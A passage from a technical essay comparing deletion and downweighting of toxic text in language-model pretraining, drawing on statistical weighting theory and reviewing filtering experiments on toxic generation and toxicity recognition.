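Training also stops before the model has fitted everything. Under plain gradient descent, a low weight slows the learning of any pattern that occurs only in toxic text. In the simplest case, the error on such a pattern shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the weight. If training at full weight would remove 99% of the error, training for the same time at a weight of 0.1 would remove only 37%. Learning slows much less for patterns that also occur in harmless text, such as the grammar of a threat quoted in a court report.

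Limited capacity and early stopping both make a low weight act more like deletion, so provoked toxicity should fall further than the table predicts. Recognition should fall too, and the derivation does not show which falls faster.

#### Weights on parts of a document

The weight cancels within the toxic class only if it is the same for the whole document. If the developer weights tokens separately, the ideal probability of each next token is proportional to its original probability times its average weight in that context. A weight that depends on the token itself therefore changes the ideal prediction, but one that depends only on the preceding text does not, because it multiplies the probability of every possible next token equally. Lerch and colleagues make a similar distinction in forecasting between selecting cases by the forecast, which is harmless, and selecting them by the outcome,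 which is not.

Suppose an abusive post has three places where a slur and a milder word are equally likely, so the chance of three slurs is 12.5%. A weight of 0.1 on the whole document doesn't change that chance once the text is clearly toxic. A weight of 0.1 on the slurs alone reduces the chance of a slur at each place from 50% to 9%, and the chance of all three to less than 0.1%.

Token weights can therefore reduce provoked toxicity where document weights hardly affect it. But they also make the model's predictions about abusive writing inaccurate, because it predicts milder language than abusive people use. It is hard to tell from the mathematics whether this makes the model worse at recognizing abuse.

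The same distortion occurs when developers weight tokens for other reasons. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) proposes larger weights for words that are common in a document but rare in the corpus. A model that fitted this loss perfectly would use such words too often.

#### Optimizers that rescale gradients

Most language models train with Adam or a similar adaptive optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's size. Multiplying the entire loss by 0.1 makes both numbers ten times smaller, so the update stays the same.

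Adam's rescaling doesn't cancel the weights of different documents in a batch. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the batch gradient combines the sources in their weighted proportions before Adam rescales it. In its experiments with three synthetic data sources, Adam made training faster overall, but the sources with heavier weights still converged first.

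However, the weight does cancel for a parameter that only one kind of text affects. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) derives this for networks that perform several image tasks at once, showing that under Adam a task's loss weight cancels for the parameters that only that task uses but still matters for the shared ones.

If a slur occurs only in toxic documents, the gradient for its input vector comes entirely from those documents, so Adam may update the vector nearly as fast with a loss weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1. With a sampling weight of 0.1, the slur appears a tenth as often, and Adam does not fully make up for that. Most of a language model's parameters are shared between toxic and harmless text, so Adam's offsetting of the loss weight probably matters only for rare words and other specialized features.

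### Weights that fade during training

A more serious objection to loss weights is that they may end up having no effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The networks were overparameterized, meaning they had enough parameters to classify every training image correctly. Early in training, the weights clearly influenced how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this influence had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data.

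On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights agreed on a test image's label, with each model's answer decided by a majority vote over nine runs. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. Switching to the Adam optimizer also weakened the effect of the weights, as did deliberately mislabelling 5% of the training images. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

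*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why this happens. Once a linear classifier separates two classes perfectly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its parameters. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary moves towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That position depends on where the examples are, so positive weights affect only how quickly the classifier reaches it. The paper also proves that a neural network that separates its data ends up with the same maximum margin whatever the weights, provided the regularization is very weak.

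Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the shape of the loss and not the number of parameters. For an example that the classifier gets right by a margin z, the usual loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight of 0.1 gives

$$0.1\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z+2.3)}$$

The weight is equivalent to adding 2.3 to the margin z. This matters when z is 1 but hardly at all when z is 100, so the weight matters less as training continues and the margins grow. With a loss that falls like 1/z, a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying the margin by 10, which matters however large the margin is. In image experiments, such losses restored the effect of the weights and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. Stopping training early helped with both kinds of loss.

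The effect of weights on toxic text seems unlikely to fade in a single pass over the data, although in principle it could do so here as well, because next-token prediction uses the standard loss. The same few words can have many continuations, and no model can make all of them certain. Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier can't separate its data, the weights do determine the solution on the part it can't separate. A pretraining run also ends long before the stage at which the effect disappeared. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model called BERT to detect paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, loss weights still made a large difference to mathematics scores at the end of a pretraining run.

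A model is more likely to memorize downweighted text if it sees that text many times. A passage of several hundred words usually has only one continuation in the corpus, so a large enough model can memorize it, and with enough repetition may do so even at a low weight. The risk is greater for developers who make repeated passes over a small corpus, or fine-tune on a small set of weighted examples, than for those who train on each document once.

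Removing examples still works in that situation. Byrd and Lipton found that training on fewer images of one class changed the final predictions, even though weighting the loss did not. To get the same benefit over many passes, a developer would have to keep one fixed subset of the toxic documents, because drawing a new random tenth on each pass would eventually show the model nearly all of them.

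## Trimming, capping and stabilizing weights

Most of the methods statisticians use to adjust weights deal with weights that are too large. A developer who downweights toxic text creates small weights, so only part of the theory applies to the choice between deleting the text and giving it a low weight.

### Why statisticians weight data

Surveys often deliberately sample some groups at higher rates than others. Suppose a health agency interviews 1 in 100 city residents but only 1 in 1,000 rural residents because rural travel is expensive. To estimate a national average, it counts each city answer 100 times and each rural answer 1,000 times. Haziza and Beaumont, in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, define this starting weight as the inverse of a unit's probability of entering the sample.

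Medical researchers use the same idea when doctors, rather than random assignment, decide who gets a treatment. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) uses the example of AZT, an HIV drug. If sicker patients are more likely to get AZT, a plain comparison makes the drug look worse than it is. The researcher therefore weights each patient by the inverse of the probability that someone in the same condition would get the treatment this patient got. A patient with a weight of 4 counts as four patients in an imaginary population where treatment doesn't depend on measured health.

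A healthy patient who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the drug, and got it, counts as a thousand patients. If that patient dies in a car accident, the drug looks deadly. Robins and colleagues warn that a few such patients can dominate the analysis and give the estimate a large variance.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted units that would give the same precision. If independent observations all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of m observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

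$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, write the same quantity, the effective sample size, as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, it equals n. If 99 documents have weight 1 and one has weight 100, it is 199²/10,099, or about 4.

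Such losses are common. In *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children*, weighting reduced a sample of roughly 170,000 to an effective size of 27,691, or 16.3% of the original.

Now take 100 documents, 5 of them toxic, and vary the weight on the toxic ones:

| Weight on toxic documents | Toxic share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 0% | 95 |
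| 0.1 | 0.5% | 96 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 99 |
| 1 | 5% | 100 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 96 |
| 10 | 34% | 35 |

Between 0 and 1, the effective sample size rises with the weight, so any low weight gives more precision than deletion. If the developer replaces the deleted documents with new harmless ones, the effective sample size after deletion returns to 100. A weight of 0.1 gives a figure 4% lower, the same small penalty as in the earlier calculation of gradient noise. The large losses come from weights well above 1, so concern about variance is little reason to prefer deletion to a low weight.

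Graded weights don't change this conclusion as long as none exceeds 1. Each w² is then at most w, so the effective sample size is at least the sum of the weights. For example, a corpus whose weights add up to 80 million has an effective sample size of at least 80 million documents.

The formula assumes that every unit is equally informative, and it can be badly wrong when they aren't. Zipf and Valliant draw 50 mental health organizations to estimate total spending, giving those with more beds a higher chance of selection. The formula gives an effective sample size of 8. A method that uses the link between beds and spending gives 70, more than the actual sample, because the large organizations do so much of the spending. By the same reasoning, a weight of 10 on a few good content-moderation manuals might be worth the extra noise.

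The effective sample size also depends on what the model is meant to learn. If it is meant to learn how people reply to insults, and only the toxic documents contain insults, deletion leaves no examples. A loss weight of 0.1 leaves an effective sample of five, though the model learns more slowly from those documents. The overall figures of 95 and 96 do not show this difference.

### Dividing by the average weight

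Robins and colleagues reduce extreme weights by changing the numerator. Where A is the treatment and L the patient's measured health, the ordinary weight is 1/Pr(A | L), and the stabilized weight is

$$sw = \frac{\Pr(A = a)}{\Pr(A = a \mid L = l)}$$

Suppose 1% of patients take an unusually high dose, for reasons unrelated to their health. Each gets an ordinary weight of 1/0.01 = 100, although there is nothing to correct. The stabilized weight is 0.01/0.01 = 1. The numerator removes the part of the weight due to the rarity of the dose and leaves the part due to the patients' health.

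Stabilizing has no benefit when the researcher estimates each treatment's average outcome separately, because it multiplies all the weights within a treatment group by the same constant, which cancels. Stabilizing helps when the researcher assumes a simple relation between dose and outcome, such as a straight line, so that patients on common doses also help estimate outcomes at rare ones. The estimates stay unbiased if the assumption is right. If the true relation is curved, the line will fit best at the common doses and may be very inaccurate at the rare ones.

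For a developer, the nearest equivalent is to divide every weight by the average weight. With 5% toxic text at a weight of 0.1, the average is 0.955, so harmless documents get 1.05 and toxic ones 0.105. The ratio between them is still ten, and the effective sample size is still 96, but the division keeps the typical size of the updates constant. Without this step, if a developer gave 60% of a corpus a weight of 0.1, the average would be 0.46, and plain gradient descent would take steps less than half as large. Differences from an unweighted model would then partly reflect a lower effective learning rate, although Adam would cancel most of the change in scale.

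The average should come from the whole corpus. Some programs might divide by the average weight in each batch, which can undo the downweighting. A toxic document alone in its batch would get a weight of 0.1/0.1 = 1. With one harmless document beside it, it would get 0.18, still well above the 0.105 it gets with the corpus average. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes the same fault in simulations. A sample with too many low-weight points has a low average weight, so dividing by that average increases the influence of points that were already too numerous. The resulting bias is negligible in large samples, so a batch of several thousand documents should be safe, but averaging over only the four long documents that a processor handles at a time is not.

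### Capping large weights

A cap τ replaces each weight by

$$w' = \min(w, \tau)$$

The terminology is inconsistent. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) call this operation trimming in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, but *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* uses "trimming" to mean removing units and treats truncation as a separate method.

Capping reduces variance but introduces bias, because anything above the cap counts for less than it should. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that, in a closely related method, the estimate is unbiased without a cap but its variance may be infinite. Setting the cap to 0 eliminates the variance, but only because the estimate is then 0 whatever the data.

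Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, studies how high the cap should be. In importance sampling, a researcher wants to know something about a target distribution f but draws from a more convenient distribution g, and weights each draw by f/g to correct for the difference. If h is the quantity to average, the capped estimate from n draws satisfies

$$\text{variance} \le \frac{\tau\, E_f[h^2]}{n}$$

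Both bias and variance approach zero as the sample size n grows if the cap also grows, but more slowly than n. Ionides recommends a cap of √n as a general choice when the weights average 1, which gives a cap of 100 for a sample of 10,000.

For a corpus of 400 million documents, the rule would allow a weight of 20,000, which is too high to be a useful limit. The noise in a single update depends on the batch, and for a batch of 1,000 documents the rule gives a cap of about 32. Even that seems high for language models, because a document with a sampling weight of 32 would appear 32 times per pass and the model might memorize it.

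Survey agencies often preserve the total weight by spreading the excess over the other units. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, describe a procedure from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a programme of school tests. It limits each weight to

$$w_k \le \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\sum_i w_i^2}$$

with c usually set to 10, redistributes the excess, and repeats until no weight is over the limit. For the 100 documents with one weight of 100, the first pass lowers that weight to about 32. Further passes bring it down to 6.5 while the other weights rise from 1 to 1.9, and the effective sample size climbs from 4 to 95. The price is that the developer wanted one document to count a hundred times as much as another, and it now counts 3.3 times as much.

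Whether the lower variance is worth the added bias depends on the data. NCES presumes in *Trimming of School Base Weights* that the fall in variance more than makes up for a small bias. Potter and Zheng tested several capping rules on 1,000 samples of US census districts. Total error fell for three of five variables, but it could rise for variables strongly correlated with the weights. If the units with the largest weights have the smallest values, unequal weights make the estimate more stable, and a cap removes that benefit.

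The simulations by Lee and colleagues give less reason to expect that one cap will always work. They estimated a known treatment effect in thousands of artificial datasets of 500 people each. In the hardest scenario, a simple logistic regression produced incorrect weights, and the estimated effect was off by 30.3%. Capping the weights at their 87th percentile reduced this bias to 6.5%. When the weights came from boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, capping did not help in any scenario. For every method, going below the best cap substantially increased the bias while the standard error kept falling, so a researcher who checked only the standard error would have thought the results were improving. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should improve the model that produces the weights before capping them.

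Developers can apply that advice to toxicity scores. If a classifier gives harmless dialect text a score of 0.95, calibrating the classifier corrects the score, while capping the weights only reduces the error's effect. The researchers also warn that someone could choose a cap to get a desired result, so a developer comparing treatments should fix the cap before looking at the results.

A cap on weights is useful when a developer gives some text extra weight, or computes weights with a formula that can produce very large values, such as exponentiating a reward. A developer who only lowers weights does not need a cap.

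### Dropping units and changing the question

Economists who evaluate job training often have to compare trainees with people who would never have enrolled. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, deal with this by dropping people. Let e be the probability that a person with given characteristics gets the treatment. If outcomes are equally variable for everyone, the variance of the estimated average effect is proportional to the average of

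$$\frac{1}{e(1-e)}$$

The quantity 1/(e(1 − e)), where e is a person's probability of treatment, is 4 when e is 0.5, about 11 when e is 0.1 and about 101 when e is 0.01. Including a few people with extreme probabilities can therefore make an estimate less precise. The researchers derive the best cutoff and show that dropping everyone outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 works nearly as well for a wide range of distributions. In a much-studied dataset on a training programme, their method drops 2,363 of 2,675 people, which they calculate reduces the variance by a factor of about 160,000.

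The precise estimate applies only to the 312 people left after trimming. Crump and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it partly by comparison with the median, which statisticians often report because they can estimate it more precisely than the mean. They also note that studying a subgroup may be enough to find out whether a drug harms anyone.

Deleting toxic documents also changes a language model's training task, which becomes predicting what comes next in web text without those documents. An economist can tell readers that the answer covers only certain people, but a deployed model still has to reply when users paste in the kind of text its developer deleted.

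The same paper contains a result that favours soft weights. When weights can take any value, and outcomes are again equally variable, weighting each person in proportion to e(1 − e) gives the most precise estimate. That product is 0.25 when e is 0.5, 0.09 when e is 0.1 and about 0.01 when e is 0.01. Dropping people allows only weights of 0 and 1, so it can't be more precise than the best soft weights. The result doesn't show that soft weights train better models, because precision is hardly a concern when a developer downweights a small share of toxic text. But it gives little support to a statistical argument for deletion.

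### A minimum weight

Inverse probability weights are defined only when the probability is above zero. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* states this condition for every combination of patient history and treatment. Weighting cannot restore a type of unit that has no chance of being sampled. Researchers who run simulations can prevent this problem by setting a minimum probability.

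Hesterberg gives an example of what can go wrong without one. To estimate how often a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which happens 1% of the time, a researcher can draw values centred on 2.326 instead of 0 and weight them accordingly. This reduces the variance of that estimate by a factor of 37. It also increases the variance of the estimated average by a factor of 1,433, because the draws now rarely come from the lower half of the distribution. The remedy, called a defensive mixture, is to take a fixed share λ of the draws from the original distribution f and the rest from the specialized one, g₀:

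$$g(x) = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g_0(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

No weight can then exceed 1/λ. With suitably normalized weights, the variance in large samples is at most 1/λ times that of ordinary sampling, whatever the researcher is estimating. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the example, setting λ to 0.1 raised the mean squared error for the rare event only from 0.068 to 0.075 (in squared percentage points) and lowered the error for the average from about 16 to about 0.1.

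A developer can copy this design by drawing a tenth of the training text from the unfiltered corpus and the rest from the filtered one. If 5% of the unfiltered corpus is toxic, 0.5% of the training text will be, which is equivalent to giving toxic documents a weight of a little under 0.1. No kind of text can become more than ten times rarer than it was in the unfiltered corpus, including text that the filter removed by mistake, such as pages in a dialect, and kinds of text that the developer never thought about.

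For a model that fits the mixture perfectly, the guarantee is remarkably strong. Its probability for any document is at least λf(x), so its loss is at most

$$-\ln g(x) \le -\ln f(x) + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.1, the extra loss compared with a perfect model of the unfiltered corpus is at most 2.3 for the whole document, or 0.0023 per token for a 1,000-token document. If the document is deleted, the extra loss has no upper limit. For a real model, the minimum weight guarantees only that the text stays in the training data.

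Spreading the guarantee over many kinds of text can take up a large share of training. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, used several sampling distributions at once. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, say Owen and Zhou's method can keep the variance within a known factor of what the best of those distributions would have given, even if nobody knows which one is best. Equal shares give the best worst case, but He and Owen consider them conservative when there are many distributions. A developer who reserved 1% of training for each of 20 kinds of toxic text would devote a fifth of the run to toxic text, which would upweight it if it made up only 5% of the corpus.

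For hazardous knowledge, a minimum weight defeats the purpose, which is to keep the model ignorant.

### Is toxic text contamination?

Robust statistics provides a different argument for removing text. Its methods produce estimates that can't be ruined by a few observations that are errors or come from the wrong source. Suppose a student weighs a 10-gram object ten times and records 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10, 10, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and, after misplacing a decimal point, 100. The ordinary mean is 19.0 grams.

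A trimmed mean drops a fixed percentage of the values from each end. As Ramsey and Ramsey explain, a 10% trim removes the top and bottom 10%, here 9.8 and 100, and the mean of the rest is 10.1. Winsorizing keeps all ten values but moves the extreme ones to their nearest neighbours, so 100 becomes 10.3 and 9.8 becomes 9.9. The mean is again 10.1. Huber's method gives full weight to values near the estimate and less to distant ones:

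$$w_i = \min\!\left(1, \frac{k}{|x_i - \hat\mu|}\right)$$

With k set to 1 gram, the value of 100 gets a weight of about 0.01, and the estimate is 10.2. Trimming corresponds to deleting text, and Huber's method to downweighting it. Winsorizing changes the value, so its counterpart would be rewriting an abusive sentence in milder words. All three work about equally well in this example, so robust statistics gives no clear reason to prefer removal either.

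The methods all assume that the unwanted values carry no information about the quantity of interest. This is obviously true of the weighings, but much less true of the example in *Computing Robust Estimators*, which uses the city populations of American states in the 1990 census. The trimmed and Winsorized means are both smaller than the ordinary mean there, because a few states have very large cities. Those cities are real, and someone planning a national transport budget would be wrong to leave them out.

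Deleting garbled text usually loses little. A page of repeated search keywords or broken menu text is either a corrupted copy of something else or meaningless, and few users will want a model to continue it. Scanning errors are an exception, because users do upload badly scanned documents, and a model that has seen some of these errors in training may read them better.

Toxic text is part of what people write, not a corrupted version of other text. Some people who receive threats will paste one into a chatbot and ask whether they should call the police, so the model will have to read the kind of text that its developer doesn't want it to produce. Treating toxic text as contamination would be reasonable only for a model that never has to read what people send it.

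Some text is hazardous because it is accurate, as a paper on flu transmission usually is. A developer who deletes such a paper does so to withhold information, not to improve an estimate, so the deletion has to be justified on security grounds.

Robust methods would also select the wrong documents. They select observations that lie far from the rest, and the natural measure of distance for a language model is the loss. A stock insult has a low loss because it is easy to predict, while a paragraph of Welsh in a mostly English corpus has a high one. A training program that reduced the weight of high-loss text would therefore keep the insult and suppress the Welsh. To avoid this, developers need a separate toxicity score, and they then trim only the toxic end of the scale. This always moves the centre of the distribution, unlike trimming both ends of a symmetric one.

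### Weights that express a preference

Inverse probability weights have correct values. If the health agency interviewed 1 in 1,000 rural residents, the correct weight is 1,000, and a weight of 500 would make the national average wrong. A statistician who caps that weight knows what quantity the uncapped estimate was meant to measure, so the bias is well defined, and it makes sense to look for the cap with the smallest total error.

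A developer who gives toxic text a weight of 0.1 wants a model that writes less of it, and deliberately makes the training data less representative of the web. The weight does not correct a sampling error, as it would if the crawler had collected toxic pages at ten times the proper rate. The developer cannot use a formula for bias and variance to choose between 0.1, 0.3 and 0, because each weight defines its own target distribution and is unbiased for it. The developer has to choose by measuring what the resulting models do.

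The results about variance and coverage still apply despite this difference, since they depend only on the weights, not the reasons for them. Weights that give an effective sample size of 96 do so whether they were chosen to correct a survey or to reduce the influence of insults. The advice on the best cap or the best rule for dropping units carries over less easily, because it assumes that the aim is a precise estimate.

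The original theory does apply exactly to one of developers' jobs, checking a filter. Suppose a filter flags 50,000 of a million pages, and annotators label 1,000 random pages from the flagged group and 1,000 from the rest. Each flagged page in the sample stands for 50 pages, and each unflagged page for 950. If 10 of the unflagged pages turn out to be toxic, the developer should estimate that about 9,500 toxic pages got past the filter. These weights come from known sampling probabilities, and changing them would make the estimate wrong. However, a single labeling mistake in the unflagged group changes the estimate by 950 pages.

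## Experiments that remove or add toxic documents

Most experiments on toxic pretraining text give each document a weight of either 0 or 1. Researchers remove some toxic documents, or add extra ones, and measure how the trained models behave. The results give a rough idea of how much of its ability to recognize toxic text a model loses when such documents are removed, and so how much downweighting them instead could preserve.

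### Deleting documents above a toxicity score

Longpre and colleagues ran the main early experiment in a study for which they trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They used two corpora, C4 without its original word-list filter and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, court filings, code and medical papers. They scored each document for toxicity with the Perspective API and deleted everything above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (mildest) to 0.3 (strictest). For one C4 model they reversed the filter and deleted the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

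To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model as a classifier on three labelled datasets and computed its AUROC on four test sets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes behind them. Toxigen consists of subtle, machine-written statements about minority groups. DynaHate, which supplied two of the test sets, contains posts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier.

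The researchers measured toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, and they counted the prompts for which the Perspective API scored at least one continuation 0.5 or higher. For another set of prompts, which mentioned gender, race or religion, they averaged the share of toxic continuations. The table gives the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

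| Documents deleted | Share of C4 kept | Recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Stricter filters lowered both recognition and toxic generation, and the reversed filter raised both. The Pile models showed the same pattern with smaller changes. A threshold of 0.7 lowered recognition by 1.0% and toxic generation by 18.1%, and a threshold of 0.3 lowered them by 2.7% and 31.1%.

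The two columns use different scales, so they don't show that toxic generation falls ten or fifteen times as fast as recognition. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 (out of 100), so a fall from 84 to 76 removes about a quarter of a model's advantage over guessing. The generation measure also understates changes near the top of its range, because a model with 25 attempts will usually write something toxic after a provoking prompt. At the strictest threshold, the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, a drop of 35%. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, the chance for a single continuation would have fallen from 7.2% to 3.1%, a drop of 56%.

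### Where recognition falls

Most of the drop in toxicity recognition under the strictest C4 filter comes from DynaHate. AUROC fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on one DynaHate test set and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the other. It fell only from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames and from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen. Perhaps fine-tuning can teach any pretrained model to spot ordinary insults, but spotting posts designed to fool a classifier requires a wider knowledge of how people express hatred. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Toxigen is also meant to be difficult.

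The steep fall on DynaHate also occurred in only one model. Filtering at a threshold of 0.3 removed about the same share of the Pile as of C4, but the DynaHate scores of the model trained on the Pile dropped by only 3.4 and 2.8 points.

Longpre and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per dataset, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Their two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test set. At a threshold of 0.7, three of the four changes in recognition are smaller than that. The averages are more dependable. Whichever set of scores is the baseline, the strictest filter lowers average recognition by about 5%, and recognition falls steadily as the filter gets stricter.

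The fine-tuning may also have hidden part of the damage. Each classifier trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 labelled examples, so the model had many chances to learn what it had missed in pretraining. A model asked directly about a post without such training might show more damage.

### Toxic text or less text

At a threshold of 0.3, the filter removed 39% of C4. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller corpus repeated its documents more often. Longpre and colleagues did not train a model on a corpus with the same number of documents removed at random, so they couldn't separate the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of having less text. They acknowledge this for question answering, where the strictest filter lowered the average score by 2.7%.

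Other models in the same study provide a partial test of whether recognition of toxic text fell because of the amount of text removed. Removing code and mathematics cut the Pile by 19%, and recognition rose by 0.2%. Deleting documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 also cut it by 19%, but recognition fell by 1.6%. Removing books, only 7% of the corpus but its most toxic source, lowered recognition by 1.3%. The comparison suggests that the loss came from the kind of text removed rather than the amount, although none of these deletions was random and code was never likely to teach a model much about insults.

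The results for low-quality text are consistent with this. Deleting the 54% of C4 that least resembled books and Wikipedia improved recognition of toxic text by 1.8% and question answering slightly on average, but it also increased toxic generation by 9.6%. A developer can therefore delete much low-quality text without harming recognition, but shouldn't expect the model to generate less toxic text as a result.

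The reversed toxicity filter is harder to interpret. Deleting the least toxic 8% of C4 increases the share of toxic text in the remainder by only about a twelfth, which seems too little to raise toxic generation by 15.6%. Chance may explain part of the increase, or the deleted documents may have had some other property that made the model's writing less toxic.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran the missing control on a much smaller scale. A BabyLM is a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. About 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful. They trained one model without these sentences and another without an equal number of non-toxic ones. Both models did slightly worse on tests of grammar and world knowledge than a model trained on the full corpus, and by about the same amount,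 so the toxic sentences were no more useful for those tests than the non-toxic ones. Only removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced stereotyping, measured by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite.

Trhlik and colleagues also used a large language model to rewrite the toxic sentences in milder words, the counterpart of Winsorizing. This slightly improved the grammar and knowledge scores but reduced stereotyping surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases. The experiment supports Longpre and colleagues' suspicion that their question-answering losses came from having less data. Trhlik and colleagues did not measure recognition, so their experiment can't settle the question about it.

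In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared the effect of filtering the training data with that of using a smaller model. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting the most toxic 15%, 43% or 78% of its documents. The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting general web text as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. But the filtered model was worse than the small one at predicting toxic text, with a loss of 3.52 per token, compared with 2.91 for the small model and 2.62 for the unfiltered large one.

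Much of this damage came from the first deletion. Removing the most toxic 15% of documents raised the loss on toxic text by 0.54 and the loss on the least toxic text by only 0.03. Removing another 63% of the corpus raised the loss on toxic text by a further 0.36.

Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations. Its F1 score fell only from 0.78 without filtering to 0.73 with the strictest filter, so a model that has become very poor at predicting abuse can apparently still retain most of the information needed to identify it.

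### What deletion leaves behind

Even very strict filtering of the training data did not eliminate toxic generation. After a filter removed 78% of the training data, Welbl and colleagues' model still produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 41% of toxic prompts, down from 87%. Filtering the output instead reduced the figure to 31%. In that experiment, the model trained on unfiltered data wrote up to four candidates for each continuation, and a separate classifier chose the least toxic. Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter reduced the figure to 8%. Output filtering is therefore an alternative to deletion and downweighting for a developer whose only aim is to reduce toxic output, but it requires more computation each time the model generates text, and someone who downloads the model can turn it off.

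Some of the remaining toxicity was measurement error. Human raters judged most of the high-scoring text from heavily filtered models harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues, like Longpre and colleagues, used the Perspective API both to choose the training documents and to score the output, so a model could improve its score by avoiding words that the API wrongly penalizes. The human ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity, but the API's biases also affected what the models learned. Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

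Deletion may also leave so much toxicity because toxicity classifiers pick the wrong documents. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead chose which documents to delete using influence functions, which estimate how much a small increase in a training document's weight would change a model's behaviour. They ranked the documents in a one-billion-token corpus by estimated influence on toxic output, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting up to a tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but raised the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, by 21%.

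Coalson and colleagues found that influential documents were often full of common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. The poor results may therefore be due more to the ranking than to deletion. Still, the experiment shows that a more elaborate way of choosing documents isn't always better than a toxicity score.

Image generators trained on filtered data can also produce unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained only on images that one classifier labelled safe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Requiring four classifiers to label each training image safe lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

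### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues added toxic text to the training data of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

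Before any further treatment, models trained on a higher share of 4chan data produced more toxic text, at least up to 20%. With 10% 4chan data, the average toxicity of the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 41.4 to 49.5 for prompts from Toxigen and from 31.2 to 46.1 for Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences from the web.

The models also got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the amount of 4chan in their training data increased. To test this, the researchers showed each model four examples and then asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a statement was toxic. General knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20% 4chan. Neither score is far above the 25% expected from guessing.

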